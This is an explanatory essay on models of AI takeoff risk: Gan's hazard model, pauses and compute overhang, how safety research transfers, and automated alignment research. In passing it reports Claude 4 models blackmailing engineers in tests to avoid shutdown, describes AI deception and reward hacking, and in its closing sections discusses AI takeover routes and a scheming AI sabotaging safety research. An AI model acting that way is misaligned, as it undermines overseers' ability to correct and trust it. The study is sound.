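Gan bases the model's numbers on a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. That probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39. The 18 months and the 75 percent are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan chose the shapes of the curves himself. He stresses that the resulting numbers are not estimates.

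The lab's compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold over the takeoff. Research speed rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it, so this growth alone makes research about 2.8 times faster. With the same compute, a model at the end of the takeoff also does research ten times as fast as one at the start. Together, these effects make research about 28 times faster by the end. As a result, capability takes 15.1 months to reach the halfway point and less than three more to cover the second half.

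The hazard also becomes steeper. Measured per unit of capability, and after counting the safety knowledge that a lab builds up at full speed, it is nine times as high at the end as at the start. With an exponential curve, this puts three quarters of the danger in the upper half of the capability range, and so in the last three months. Half of the hazard at every date is state hazard and half is step hazard. Gan's formulas give this path:

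| Month | Capability F | Hazard per month | Probability of catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 4% |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.035 | 15% |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 29% |
| 17 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 18 | 1 | 1.20 | 75% |

After a year of this takeoff, less than an eighth of the total hazard would have accumulated. If the hazard stayed at its final level of 1.20 a month, the chance of a catastrophe within a single month would be about 70 percent. But the danger is concentrated at the end because Gan chose curves in which research speed and hazard both rise fast, so this result is not evidence that a real takeoff would look like this.

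The 75 percent figure is also high compared with others that Gan cites. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10 percent. A forecast for the rest of the century also covers the possibility that no such takeoff happens, so the figures are not quite comparable. A 25 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.29, about a fifth of Gan's, and a 5 percent probability to 0.05. A lower figure would shrink the hazard at every date in the same proportion, so three quarters of it would still fall in the last three months.

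### Slowing down when safety research produces nothing

People usually argue for slowing down because it gives safety researchers more time. Gan isolates the effect of slowing itself by considering a world in which safety research produces no protection. He rescales the hazards so that full speed still means 18 months and a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

His first policy permanently cuts capability research from half of the lab's compute to 7.7 percent. At first, the lab takes about 2.5 times as long to cross each level, but the slowdown shrinks as compute grows, and the last levels take only about 27 percent longer. The takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18. The state part of the cumulative hazard rises from 0.69 to about 0.93 and the step part stays at 0.69, so the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, to just over 80 percent.

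Gan proves that any constant limit of this kind raises the risk if research produces no protection and some models carry state hazard. A slowdown does more harm near the end, when models are most dangerous. One alternative rule requires the lab to do its research with models that are 21 months old. This slows progress most just after the frontier has moved fastest, and it adds 16.8 points.

These results hold when safety research is useless or nearly so. If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes in his main scenario, the limit on capability research lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 15 percentage points, partly because the limit also moves compute into safety research.

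The extra 5.4 points also depend on comparing the two labs at the same capability level. If they are compared on the same date, the slower lab looks much safer. By month 18, it has only reached the level that the full-speed lab passed in month 9, and its probability of having caused a catastrophe is about 12 percent, compared with 75 percent for the full-speed lab. Slowing down is worse only if the lab continues to the end and nobody has used the extra year to make the later models safer.

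The comparison also leaves out any danger after the takeoff, because Gan's main scenario assumes that the danger ends there. This could happen, for example, because a very capable AI that is still under control can help to align its successors. The claim that slowing down raises state hazard depends on this assumption. If the danger continued, the faster lab would enter the most dangerous period a year earlier and would still be in it when the slower lab arrived.

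A pause can have the opposite effect from a permanent limit, even if nobody learns anything during it. Suppose the lab stops capability research for 12 months at the start. Its existing model has a state hazard of only 0.00235 a month, so waiting a year adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. Meanwhile, the lab's compute quadruples. When research resumes, the lab crosses the first levels twice as fast as it would have without the pause, and the last ones about 1.35 times as fast. The takeoff then takes 11.2 months instead of 18, so it ends only 5.2 months later than it would have without the pause.

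Crossing the dangerous levels faster reduces state hazard by 0.201, far more than the pause added. The cumulative hazard falls by 0.173 and the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 points, to about 70 percent. The lab achieves this without taking greater care, by waiting while its model is fairly harmless and then moving quickly through the part of the takeoff where each month is most dangerous. A 12-month pause that starts in month 15, when the model is already dangerous, raises the risk by 7.7 points instead.

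The benefit disappears if compute does not grow during the pause. Gan assumes that it grows at the same rate under every policy, but chip makers and investors might add less compute if labs were not allowed to train stronger models. If compute did not grow, the lab would resume at its old speed and the pause would only have added exposure.

The sizes of both effects also depend on the scenario. With a takeoff of 36 months, the limit adds 1.7 points and the early pause removes 2.3. If full speed carried a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 75, the limit would add about 3.7 points and the pause would remove about 2.7. The results depend even more on the rescaling. Gan also tries keeping the hazards from his main scenario and removing only the protection from research. The probability of catastrophe at full speed is then 99.6 percent, and neither policy changes it by more than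 half a point.

### The compute overhang

A compute overhang is compute that accumulates during a pause and that a lab can use all at once afterwards. In Gan's scenario, the early pause reduces risk because of this overhang, but many people regard the overhang as one of the main dangers of pausing. Gan cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that an international agreement could leave labs with a large amount of idle compute, making takeoff very fast once the agreement ended. Bostrom also lists an overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

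Gan's model and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's differ in how step hazard depends on speed. In Gan's equation, it is proportional to speed, so a lab that moves twice as fast has twice the step hazard per month for half as many months, and the total is unchanged. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a more general version, in which the hazard at a given technology level is proportional to speed raised to a power, (dA/dt)^ζ. Integrating over technology levels instead of time divides this by speed, so the hazard per unit of technological progress is proportional to (dA/dt)^(ζ−1).

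If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference to the total risk. The economist Charles Jones makes this assumption when he compares developing risky technologies to playing Russian roulette, where the danger depends on how many times one pulls the trigger. If ζ is below 1, moving faster reduces the total risk. If it is above 1, moving faster increases it, because running several risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another. Nobody has measured ζ, but a value above 1 seems plausible for AI, since a lab in a hurry has less time to examine each model before it starts training the next.

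When ζ is above 1, state and step hazard pull in opposite directions and there is a safest speed between the extremes. Take ζ = 2, and suppose that a lab moving at v levels a month has a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a step hazard of 0.04 × v² a month. Each level takes 1/v months to cross, so it contributes

0.01/v + 0.04 × v.

This is 0.05 at both one level a month and a quarter of a level a month. The safest speed is half a level a month, which gives 0.04. In general, the safest speed here is the square root of the ratio of the first number to the second. If models became four times as dangerous to have around, the safest speed would double.

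The newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. According to a passage quoted by 2PM, a hazard that rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation can make the safest growth rate finite, but that rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. The paper adds that the safest rate may easily be high. But if all the danger came from steps, the safest choice would be to stop for good, since the later steps would never happen.

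In Gan's scenario, whether slowing down helps depends on these assumptions. The second row of the following table gives his results, and the other rows apply his formulas to different cases. In each case, safety research is useless and the hazards are scaled so that full speed carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. The figures are changes in that probability, in percentage points.

| Source of the danger | Permanent limit on research compute | 12-month pause at the start |
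|---|---|---|
| All step, proportional to speed | 0 | 0 |
| Half state, half step proportional to speed | +5.4 | −4.7 |
| All state | +9.6 | −10.3 |
| Half state, half step rising with the square of speed | +1.6 | +2.7 |
| All step, rising with the square of speed | −10.4 | +10.9 |

If the danger comes only from having powerful models, the limit is harmful and the early pause is helpful. If it comes only from building them, and building them quickly is disproportionately risky, the limit is helpful and the early pause is harmful. If the danger is split evenly between the two, the pause raises the risk once step hazard grows faster than about the 1.6th power of speed. A squared relationship would therefore make Gan's early pause backfire, but a small departure from proportionality would not.

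Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer one reason why fast progress might be less dangerous than these calculations suggest. A society that responds well would take more precautions when several risky developments arrive together, and some precautions cover all of them at no extra cost. For example, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens protects against every biological experiment under way. In their model, this can make faster progress safer even when ζ is well above 1. But they point out that other precautions, such as the safety equipment in each laboratory, have to be paid for separately every time. Much of AI testing is like this, because evaluators have to examine each new model.

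After a one-year pause, a lab could also leave the overhang unused by following its original schedule, with one eighth of its compute in capability research instead of half. It would then cross every level at the same speed as if it had never paused, so the pause would not change its step hazard, whatever the value of ζ. Without any learning, the early pause would add only the 0.028 of state hazard from the year of waiting, which raises the probability of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points.

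## How does safety research turn into protection for stronger models?

The safety stock grew by one unit a year in the four-curve example, and the calculations about speed mostly assumed that it did not grow. A fuller model needs assumptions about where the stock comes from: how much protection a month of safety research adds, how much extra resources speed up the research, whether researchers can do it before the dangerous systems exist, and how much of it still works on stronger models.

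Gan puts these assumptions into one equation for the growth of safety knowledge:

dS/dt = σ(F) × y(s) − d × (dF/dt) × S.

The safety yield, σ(F), is how much knowledge a month of research at the usual effort adds when capability is F. The learning multiplier, y(s), shows how much faster or slower research goes when safety gets a share s of the lab's compute instead of the usual 5 percent. The last term is the knowledge that stops working as capability advances, and d sets the rate.

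Suppose the yield is 0.086 a month, the lab makes the usual effort, and its stock is 1. If capability rises by 0.05 a month and d is 0.69, research adds 0.086 to the stock in a month and capability progress removes 0.035, so the stock grows by about 0.05. Gan's main scenario sets d to zero and keeps the yield constant.

### Where the 8.3 percent comes from

Gan's yield is 0.0861 a month. Since a stock S multiplies the hazard by e^(−S), one month of research multiplies every later hazard by e^(−0.0861), a reduction of 8.3 percent. The reductions compound, so about eight months of research halves the hazard and a year removes 64 percent of it.

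Gan worked this number out backwards from two judgments by the AI Futures Project. It put the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent for a full-speed takeoff and at around 40 percent if regulators capped each company's risk. In cumulative hazard, that is a fall from 1.386 to 0.511. Gan represents the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. The lab's compute stands still, safety research continues at the usual effort, and the lab then follows its original path a year late. The yield has to satisfy

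0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12σ))/σ + 1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511.

The first term is the hazard from the existing model during the pause, and the second is the hazard on the original path after a year of extra learning. With σ = 0.0861, the extra learning cuts the second term from 1.386 to 0.493, and the pause adds 0.018.

The 8.3 percent is therefore an opinion restated in different units. The AI Futures Project gave its figures only as an example, and the regulation it had in mind would not only give researchers more time but also push companies to withdraw misaligned models, choose safer designs and spend more on monitoring. Gan, however, attributes the whole fall in risk to research.

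Other readings of the same judgments give quite different yields. If the lab moved its idle research compute into safety during the pause, learning would be 2.16 times as fast, and the same fall in risk would imply a yield of only 3.9 percent a month at the usual effort. If regulation reduced the risk to 60 percent instead of 40, Gan's method would give 3.6 percent. The starting risk matters much less. A fall from 25 to 10 percent gives almost the same yield as a fall from 75 to 40, because the cumulative hazard shrinks by nearly the same proportion.

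Nobody has measured how much risk safety research removes. Researchers can measure how often a model deceives its users before and after a new kind of training, but they don't know how much each deception adds to the chance of catastrophe. Gan cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that safety researchers can get much more done with current models than with those of a few years earlier. If he is right, the research yields more protection than it used to, but a regulator still wouldn't know how much.

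### More compute or more time

In Gan's scenario the learning multiplier is

y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05).

Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab also learns by studying the models it has already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. The formula gives these results:

| Safety's share of compute | Speed of learning | Later hazard removed per month | Months to halve the hazard |
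|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 4.2% | 16.1 |
| 5% (usual) | 1 | 8.3% | 8.0 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 9.9% | 6.7 |
| 25% | 1.62 | 13.0% | 5.0 |
| 55% | 2.16 | 17.0% | 3.7 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 21.0% | 2.9 |

Raising safety research's share of the lab's compute twentyfold, from 5 percent to 100 percent, speeds learning only 2.7 times, but doubling the months spent doubles the knowledge produced. To learn in six months what normally takes a year, the lab would have to give safety research 45 percent of its compute, nine times the usual share. It could not learn that much in four months even with all of its compute.

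A more basic reason why money may not replace time is that deep research may have to pass through stages in order, just as builders cannot start the second storey of a skyscraper until the first is standing. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this serial depth in his essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He is less certain of it than of anything else in the essay. The business examples he knows of suggest that such work needs a head start of a couple of years at most, but that would still be too long in an 18-month takeoff.

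Gan's multiplier has no stages, so it captures this only roughly. It also depends on safety's share of compute rather than the amount, so a lab that keeps safety at 5 percent of its compute learns no faster at the end of the takeoff period than at the start, even though its total compute grows eightfold. If the half of learning that uses compute grew with the square root of the amount of safety compute, the lab would be learning 1.9 times as fast by the end.

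### Who should give up the compute

Extra compute for safety has to be taken from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two options for a lab that starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent serving customers.

Taking compute for safety research from customers leaves the arrival date of each capability level unchanged, while taking it from capability research slows progress. Safety knowledge then has longer to build up before each level, but each model stays in use longer before the next one replaces it. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the compute that the lab can release once its capability research is finished.

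With Gan's baseline numbers, a unit of safety compute taken from capability research cuts 25 percent more hazard than a unit taken from customers. But taking it from capability research also delays the end of takeoff, when the lab releases compute that customers might use. If customers could use all of that compute, they would lose less for the same reduction in hazard by giving up compute now. If they could use none of it, capability research would be the better source. The two sources break even when customers would receive 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after takeoff.

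Whether capability research or customers would be the better source of compute for safety research also depends on how safety research works. If nine tenths of learning about safety needed no dedicated compute, capability research would be the better source, however much compute customers could use later. Slowing capability growth would give all of that learning more time, whereas extra compute would add little. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as the fitted value, taking compute from capability research would reduce hazard less than taking the same amount from customers.

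A lab that already spends heavily on research also gives up less by slowing down. Capability research should be worthwhile in every case when the research share is above 64 percent. Gan reports that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73 percent or more would exceed that threshold if it all went to research, but it includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

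The timing of the extra safety compute also matters. Suppose the lab can withhold up to 11.5 percent of the value customers would have received from its services during takeoff. Giving safety a constant 14.8 percent of compute, with the increase taken from customer services, reaches that limit and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Concentrating the same total loss of services near the beginning lowers it to 51 percent. In that plan, safety starts with more than a third of the lab's compute and is back to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability.

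Early safety research does better because the knowledge it produces protects nearly everything that follows, and because customers lose less while models are weak and the lab has little compute. If the research yielded more as models became more capable, that would favour waiting, but the yield would have to more than triple over the takeoff period to reverse this result. The calculation also assumes that early knowledge never loses its value.

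### Working before the danger arrives

If the yield is constant, researchers learn as much about protection from a month spent on the first model of the takeoff period as from a month spent on the last. This assumption may overstate the value of early research. In Gan's scenario at full speed, 18 months of research at the usual effort removes 79 percent of the final hazard. If researchers could learn nothing useful until capability was halfway up the scale, they would have less than three months left and would remove only 22 percent.

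Ord's essay is about this problem over decades instead of months. His main reason for delaying research is what he calls nearsightedness. People who work on a distant danger may choose the wrong one, take the wrong approach, or do something that others would have done anyway with better tools. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

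Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. Correcting a field's direction saves more effort the sooner it happens, and skills last for the rest of a career. Recruitment can compound, and Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement early on could produce a hundred hours of later work. He therefore recommended a decade of mostly general preparation, followed by decades with more research on specific risks. Some specific research would still have to come early, to find out whether a risk was credible or to attract other academics.

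He added another argument that Cotton-Barratt had pointed out to him. If the danger arrives early, people will have done little work on it, so extra work matters more. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the danger arrives after 100 researcher-years of work and an 80 percent chance that it arrives after 1,000, and that the value of one more researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total. A researcher-year done now helps in both cases and is worth 0.2/100 + 0.8/1,000 = 0.0028. One done after the early date helps only in the second case and is worth 0.8/1,000 = 0.0008. The earlier researcher-year is therefore worth 3.5 times as much, but nearsightedness would outweigh this advantage if it made early work a tenth as valuable.

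When Ord wrote, the median expert in one survey gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, so he was planning for 25 years or more. The case for waiting is weaker now that his decade of preparation is over and researchers can experiment on capable AI systems instead of guessing what they will be like. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that the whole portfolio of work should reflect this uncertainty.

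Gan's equation leaves out the kind of preparation that Ord favours. Under the equation, a lab that spent a year training researchers and building better tools would not increase S by doing so, or raise its yield the following year.

### How much knowledge carries over

The last term in Gan's equation describes how much safety knowledge transfers to stronger models. When capability rises by ΔF, a fraction e^(−d × ΔF) of the lab's existing knowledge still works. If d is 0.69, half of the knowledge from the start of the takeoff period still works at the end. The loss depends on how much capability has grown, so existing knowledge still works after a pause.

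If half of the knowledge fails to transfer, the protection falls by more than half. A stock of 2.08 divides the hazard by eight, but half of that stock divides it by only 2.8, so the hazard is almost three times as high as with full transfer.

Fast progress makes this worse. At the end of Gan's full-speed takeoff, capability rises by 0.35 a month. If d is 0.69, progress at that speed destroys about a quarter of the stock each month. Research at the usual effort can replace that loss only if the stock is below about 0.36, and a larger stock shrinks. The lab ends the takeoff with a stock of 0.94 instead of 1.55, and its research removes 61 percent of the final hazard instead of 79 percent. Poor transfer can also change the best date for a pause.

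If d is constant, the loss is gradual. Soares's sharp left turn would be a sudden loss at one capability level, and a model with d fitted to earlier, smoother progress would not predict it.

Recent experiments give some idea of how well alignment methods transfer, and the most encouraging are in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery of users and reward hacking, and had AI agents search for training methods that reduced them in small open models. The agents could try many ideas because each training run took about 30 minutes on a single chip. They worked towards three to five benchmarks for each failure, and the researchers kept a further benchmark hidden from them.

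Chen and colleagues then applied a leading method for each failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For all ten failures, the training also improved the larger model's performance on the held-back benchmark. The methods also reduced bad behaviour in most of the longer test conversations, on both small and larger models.

This is good evidence that a training recipe can still work when model size increases modestly. But the small models had only about two to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and someone had already identified every failure and built tests for it. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks.

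A larger jump went less well. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. They scored methods from 0 (no improvement on the weak supervisor) to 1 (results as good as training on correct answers). On small models, AI agents found a method that scored 0.97, while the best method that two of the researchers tuned by hand scored 0.23.

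Wen and colleagues then tried another of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not found the right way to draw out the large model's judgments, so a better version might work. Still, they concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents used to find them.

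Findings about a model's inner workings may also transfer less well between models that differ more in size. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) tested whether researchers could use the circuits found in one model (the internal parts responsible for a behaviour) to locate the matching parts in another. They could, but it became harder as the difference in size grew. It was often easier from a large model to a small one, which is the less useful direction for safety.

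The clearest case of safety training failing to carry over between real model generations is Claude 4. In fictional tests, these models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. That training had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but it did not cover models that used tools and acted on their own.

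Kutasov and colleagues first tried to close the gap with about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations. The rate of bad behaviour, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Conversations in which the AI advised a user about an ethical dilemma looked very different from the tests, but they worked as well as a set of temptation examples 28 times as large. In related experiments, gains from better safety data lasted through later reinforcement learning.

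None of these studies gives a value for d, because benchmark scores don't measure hazard. But they suggest that d depends on what researchers have learned, whereas Gan's equation applies one rate to the whole stock. Good results on the current model may not reveal these differences in d. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios.

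## What happens when AI does the research on both sides?

In Gan's main scenario, better models speed up capability research, but a month of safety research yields the same protection throughout. Real developers can also use their models for safety research. When they do, each new model changes the speed of both the research that produces its successor and the research that makes that successor safe.

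### Two growth equations

Suppose that people working without AI would add g units of capability and r units of safety knowledge a month. Let p(C) be the factor by which models of capability C speed up capability research, and q(C) the factor by which they speed up safety research. Then

dC/dt = g × p(C)

dS/dt = r × q(C).

Putting both into the equation for the safety margin gives

dM/dt = r × q(C) − D′(C) × g × p(C),

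so the margin holds steady or grows as long as

q(C)/p(C) ≥ D′(C) × g/r.

The right-hand side contains the slope of the difficulty curve and the pace of human researchers, which together determined the outcome of the race before any automation. The left-hand side is the ratio of the two speed-ups. If AI makes both alignment and capability research ten times as fast, the margin keeps growing or shrinking as before, but ten times as fast.

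Dividing one growth equation by the other removes time altogether:

dS/dC = (r/g) × q(C)/p(C).

If AI speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, developers reach each capability level with the same amount of accumulated safety research as they would have had without AI's help. But they get there sooner, which leaves less time for anything AI doesn't speed up, such as passing a law.

In an example with unequal speed-ups, people working without AI add one unit of capability and one unit of safety a month. The difficulty curve is D = C, and the margin starts at 5.

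| Capability | Speed-up of capability research, p | Speed-up of safety research, q | Months | Safety gained | Margin at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 to 20 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 to 30 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 4 | −6 |
| 30 to 40 | 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | −6 |
| 40 to 50 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 4 |

Between 30 and 40, safety research runs twenty times as fast as people could do it and keeps pace with capability research, but the shortfall is unchanged. To close it, AI would have to speed up safety research more than capability research for a time, or the difficulty curve would have to be flatter, or capability growth slower. The shortfall lasts less than two months. That short duration is good if the danger is mostly state hazard, but it gives governments very little time to notice the problem and act.

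Neither p nor q is simply the amount by which AI speeds up the researchers, because research also needs compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If AI quadruples research labour and compute stays fixed, progress is about 2.1 times as fast. If compute quadruples too, progress is four times as fast. A lab could therefore speed up capability research more than alignment research without meaning to. Suppose AI quadruples labour for both, but the lab quadruples compute only for capability research. Then p is 4 and q is about 2.1, even though AI is equally good at both kinds of work.

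The exponents could also differ between the two sides. If safety research relied less on large experiments and had a labour exponent of 0.8, the same fourfold increase in labour with compute fixed would triple its speed, and AI would speed up safety research more than capabilities research. Nobody has measured the exponent for safety research.

### Why the requirement may peak in the middle

In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt applies his safety tax to AI. Unlike most technologies, AI may change people's ability to manage it, because it may help them do research and sign treaties. Better solar panels, for example, do little to help with either. The amount of safety work a society gets depends on what it spends and on how well AI has automated that work, so automating capability research before safety research raises the tax. In the third row of the table, where p is 10 and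 q is 4, spending on safety would have to rise 2.5 times relative to spending on capability to cancel the difference.

His case for a peak at mild to moderate superintelligence is that the required tax is lower on either side.

Early artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means systems about as good as people at research and strategic planning, has few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. Such systems would struggle to build an independent power base. They could work through criminal groups, but it's unclear that they would outcompete criminals who use AI for their own purposes. To set up a rival AI lab, they would have to steal an enormous amount of compute and run a large organisation without anyone noticing. They might instead stay inside a leading lab and quietly steer its work. But the lab has the hard power, so the AI would need an overwhelming advantage in information,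 and the lab can look for signs of this.

That last route seems to be the weakest part of his case for an easy start. The more of the research AI does, the more information it has that its supervisors lack. A system too weak to seize power could also cause harm later by leaving a flaw in the safety methods used on its successors.

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to have fallen by the time AI approaches strong superintelligence. He thinks there must be some way to build a mind whose design makes its thinking safe and useful with little supervision. The first such minds might need a lot of oversight, but research should find better designs. Moderately superintelligent systems would also have worked out much of the general theory of aligning smarter systems, leaving researchers to handle the details specific to each new one. A new kind of AI could make these methods obsolete, though he expects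 some of the broader lessons to still apply.

The middle period is also when p and q are most likely to diverge. Before it, people still do the work of automating each field, and no field can get very far ahead at human speed. After it, AI can automate nearly everything, so the balance depends mostly on where people direct the compute. In between, AI may be superhuman in some fields of research and not yet in others. Safety research could be the field that pulls ahead, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges, but the period is still dangerous because capabilities research could pull ahead instead.

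He gives two reasons to expect capability research to pull ahead. First, its metrics are better. A developer can check whether a new training method raises a test score, and can have AI search for methods that do, but good measures of safety are harder to design. Second, safety research may need a kind of philosophical competence, the ability to recognise which directions are safer when no test can settle the question.

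Cotton-Barratt suspects that both advantages fade. He considers simple metrics "in some sense a crutch", because an AI that understands a field deeply enough can use its own judgement instead. Even if he is wrong, a stronger AI should be better at designing simple metrics that track real safety. He also expects systems near strong superintelligence to be philosophically competent in some sense.

In the equations, q/p would drop below 1 and then recover. The table shows that this recovery would only stop the margin from shrinking. Cotton-Barratt expects a better outcome than the one in the table because he also expects the slope of the difficulty curve to fall, so that even equal speed-ups would rebuild the margin.

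He isn't very confident in any of this and offers it partly to start a discussion. If he is right about the peak, he would like more work aimed at that period, including political groundwork for accepting a high tax and faster development of AI applications that help people coordinate. Those applications lower the danger only if they arrive before the peak.

### Can AI judge which direction is safer?

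Will Aldred, commenting on the essay, doubted that even a superintelligence successfully aligned with its users' intentions would be philosophically competent unless its developers tried hard to make it so. He put the chance of competence without that effort at 30 or 40 percent. Philosophy has perhaps the fewest clear right answers of any subject, and he cited as evidence that OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, had improved far more in subjects with such answers, like calculus and chemistry, than in free-form writing.

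Cotton-Barratt replied by distinguishing strong from weak philosophical competence. Strong competence covers every philosophical question, including those about the foundations of ethics that no observation could settle. He did not claim that AI would have it, and worried that it wouldn't. Weak competence is skill at complex questions that have empirical answers nobody can yet test, where a clear framework improves predictions. One such question is whether a planned AI would do something that well-informed people would regard as terrible.

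He expects the weak ability to arrive because it will be in demand for many tasks and because developers can select for it. They can give an AI problems whose answers they know but it doesn't, and see which training methods produce good reasoning. He thinks the weak ability is enough for building stronger systems that follow their users' intentions, but not for building an AI that people could safely put in charge.

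The reply is persuasive about what developers could do eventually. But selecting for good reasoning on problems with known answers works only if the skill carries over to problems without them, which is the transfer problem again. The reply also concerns systems approaching strong superintelligence. If weak philosophical competence arrives only then, it comes after the peak, which is when safety researchers needed it most. In later comments, Aldred raised the related worry that an AI could sincerely try to do what its users want and still lack the judgement to see that they would regret the result. He wrote that things could go badly fast if developers solve the problem of getting AI to try without solving the problem of judgement.

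### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith builds a strategy on the same two speed-ups. He works at Anthropic, though he notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that he speaks only for himself. In his model, which he introduces in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), three "security factors" help people keep the capability frontier within the safety range:

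- *Safety progress* extends the range.
- *Risk evaluation* tracks how much danger a given step in capability would bring.
- *Capability restraint* holds the frontier back when necessary.

Carlsmith compares developers to an expedition in a dark cave with toxic slime on its walls. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight that shows where it is, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. The growth equations leave out risk evaluation because they treat the margin as known. A developer who thinks the margin is 2 units, but could be wrong by 3, may already have a shortfall.

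*AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. In the safety loop, safe access to better AI strengthens the three factors, which makes the next generation safe to use. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it. According to the essay, if AI does most of the capability research while slow and scarce humans do the safety research, disaster is likely unless the problem is fairly easy or people hold capability back for a long time.

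AI can contribute to all three factors. It could prove that important software is secure, which would make it harder for a rogue system to steal compute. It could forecast risks, a task with unusually clear feedback because forecasts can be checked against what happens. It could also help rivals negotiate and verify an agreement to slow down. So even if q lags behind p, AI might still protect the margin by helping people slow capability growth.

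The two loops differ because both speed-ups in the equations depend on capability and neither depends on the safety stock. A more capable model is immediately a better capability researcher, but a safer model of the same capability isn't necessarily a better safety researcher. Safety progress can therefore speed up further safety research only by way of greater capability, and Carlsmith notes that restraining capability also denies safety researchers stronger models.

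One commenter on Carlsmith's essay made a similar objection to the whole framework, arguing that most interventions move both the safety range and the capability frontier, so it is unclear why anyone should treat them as separate quantities. Carlsmith accepts that they aren't independent but still finds it natural to ask whether the safety range is keeping up with the frontier.

The growth equations don't support the stronger conclusion, which some people draw, that slowing down is nearly useless. *Against racing to AGI*, which opposes a race, sets out their argument: alignment research may depend on frontier AI both as something to study and as a researcher, so slower AI development would also slow alignment research. But at a given capability level, safety research adds r × q(C) every month, so if people halve g, each level lasts twice as long and researchers learn twice as much there.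 Slowing down would be useless only if researchers had already learned everything they could from each generation of models.

Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI can radically improve the three factors but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. This range may not exist, because the abilities needed for the most useful safety work might be enough for a takeover. It might also be too narrow. If it is two units wide and people alone add one unit of capability a month, it lasts two months. With p at 10, it lasts about six days.

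### What automated alignment research would need

Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the most important application. His milestone is an AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence would itself qualify. So if people could solve the whole problem alone, they could also take this route, and it would probably be faster. It might also work where people alone would fail.

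He says success requires people to be able to evaluate the research, deal with AI that schemes against them, and provide enough time and resources.

Research is easiest to evaluate when the goal is to improve a number, as in much capability research. Ordinary science is harder to evaluate because people have to judge whether an experiment is informative or a hypothesis fits the data, but scientists have a good record of doing so. Conceptual work, such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, is the hardest to evaluate because people can do little except think about the argument, and they have often failed to agree. Carlsmith regards much of alignment research as ordinary science. He would automate that part first, then use it to test better ways of evaluating the conceptual part.

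The experiments by Wen and colleagues fit this picture. A numerical score made the work easy to automate, but it also rewarded ideas that depended on the particular models and data used.

A scheming AI secretly works against its developers to gain power. It might sabotage safety research or withhold its best ideas while doing excellent capability research, deliberately widening the gap between p and q. Carlsmith sees three ways around this: the AI people want to use might not scheme, people might detect and prevent scheming, or they might get good research out of a schemer anyway. He finds the third option frightening, and it would require very reliable ways to check the work.

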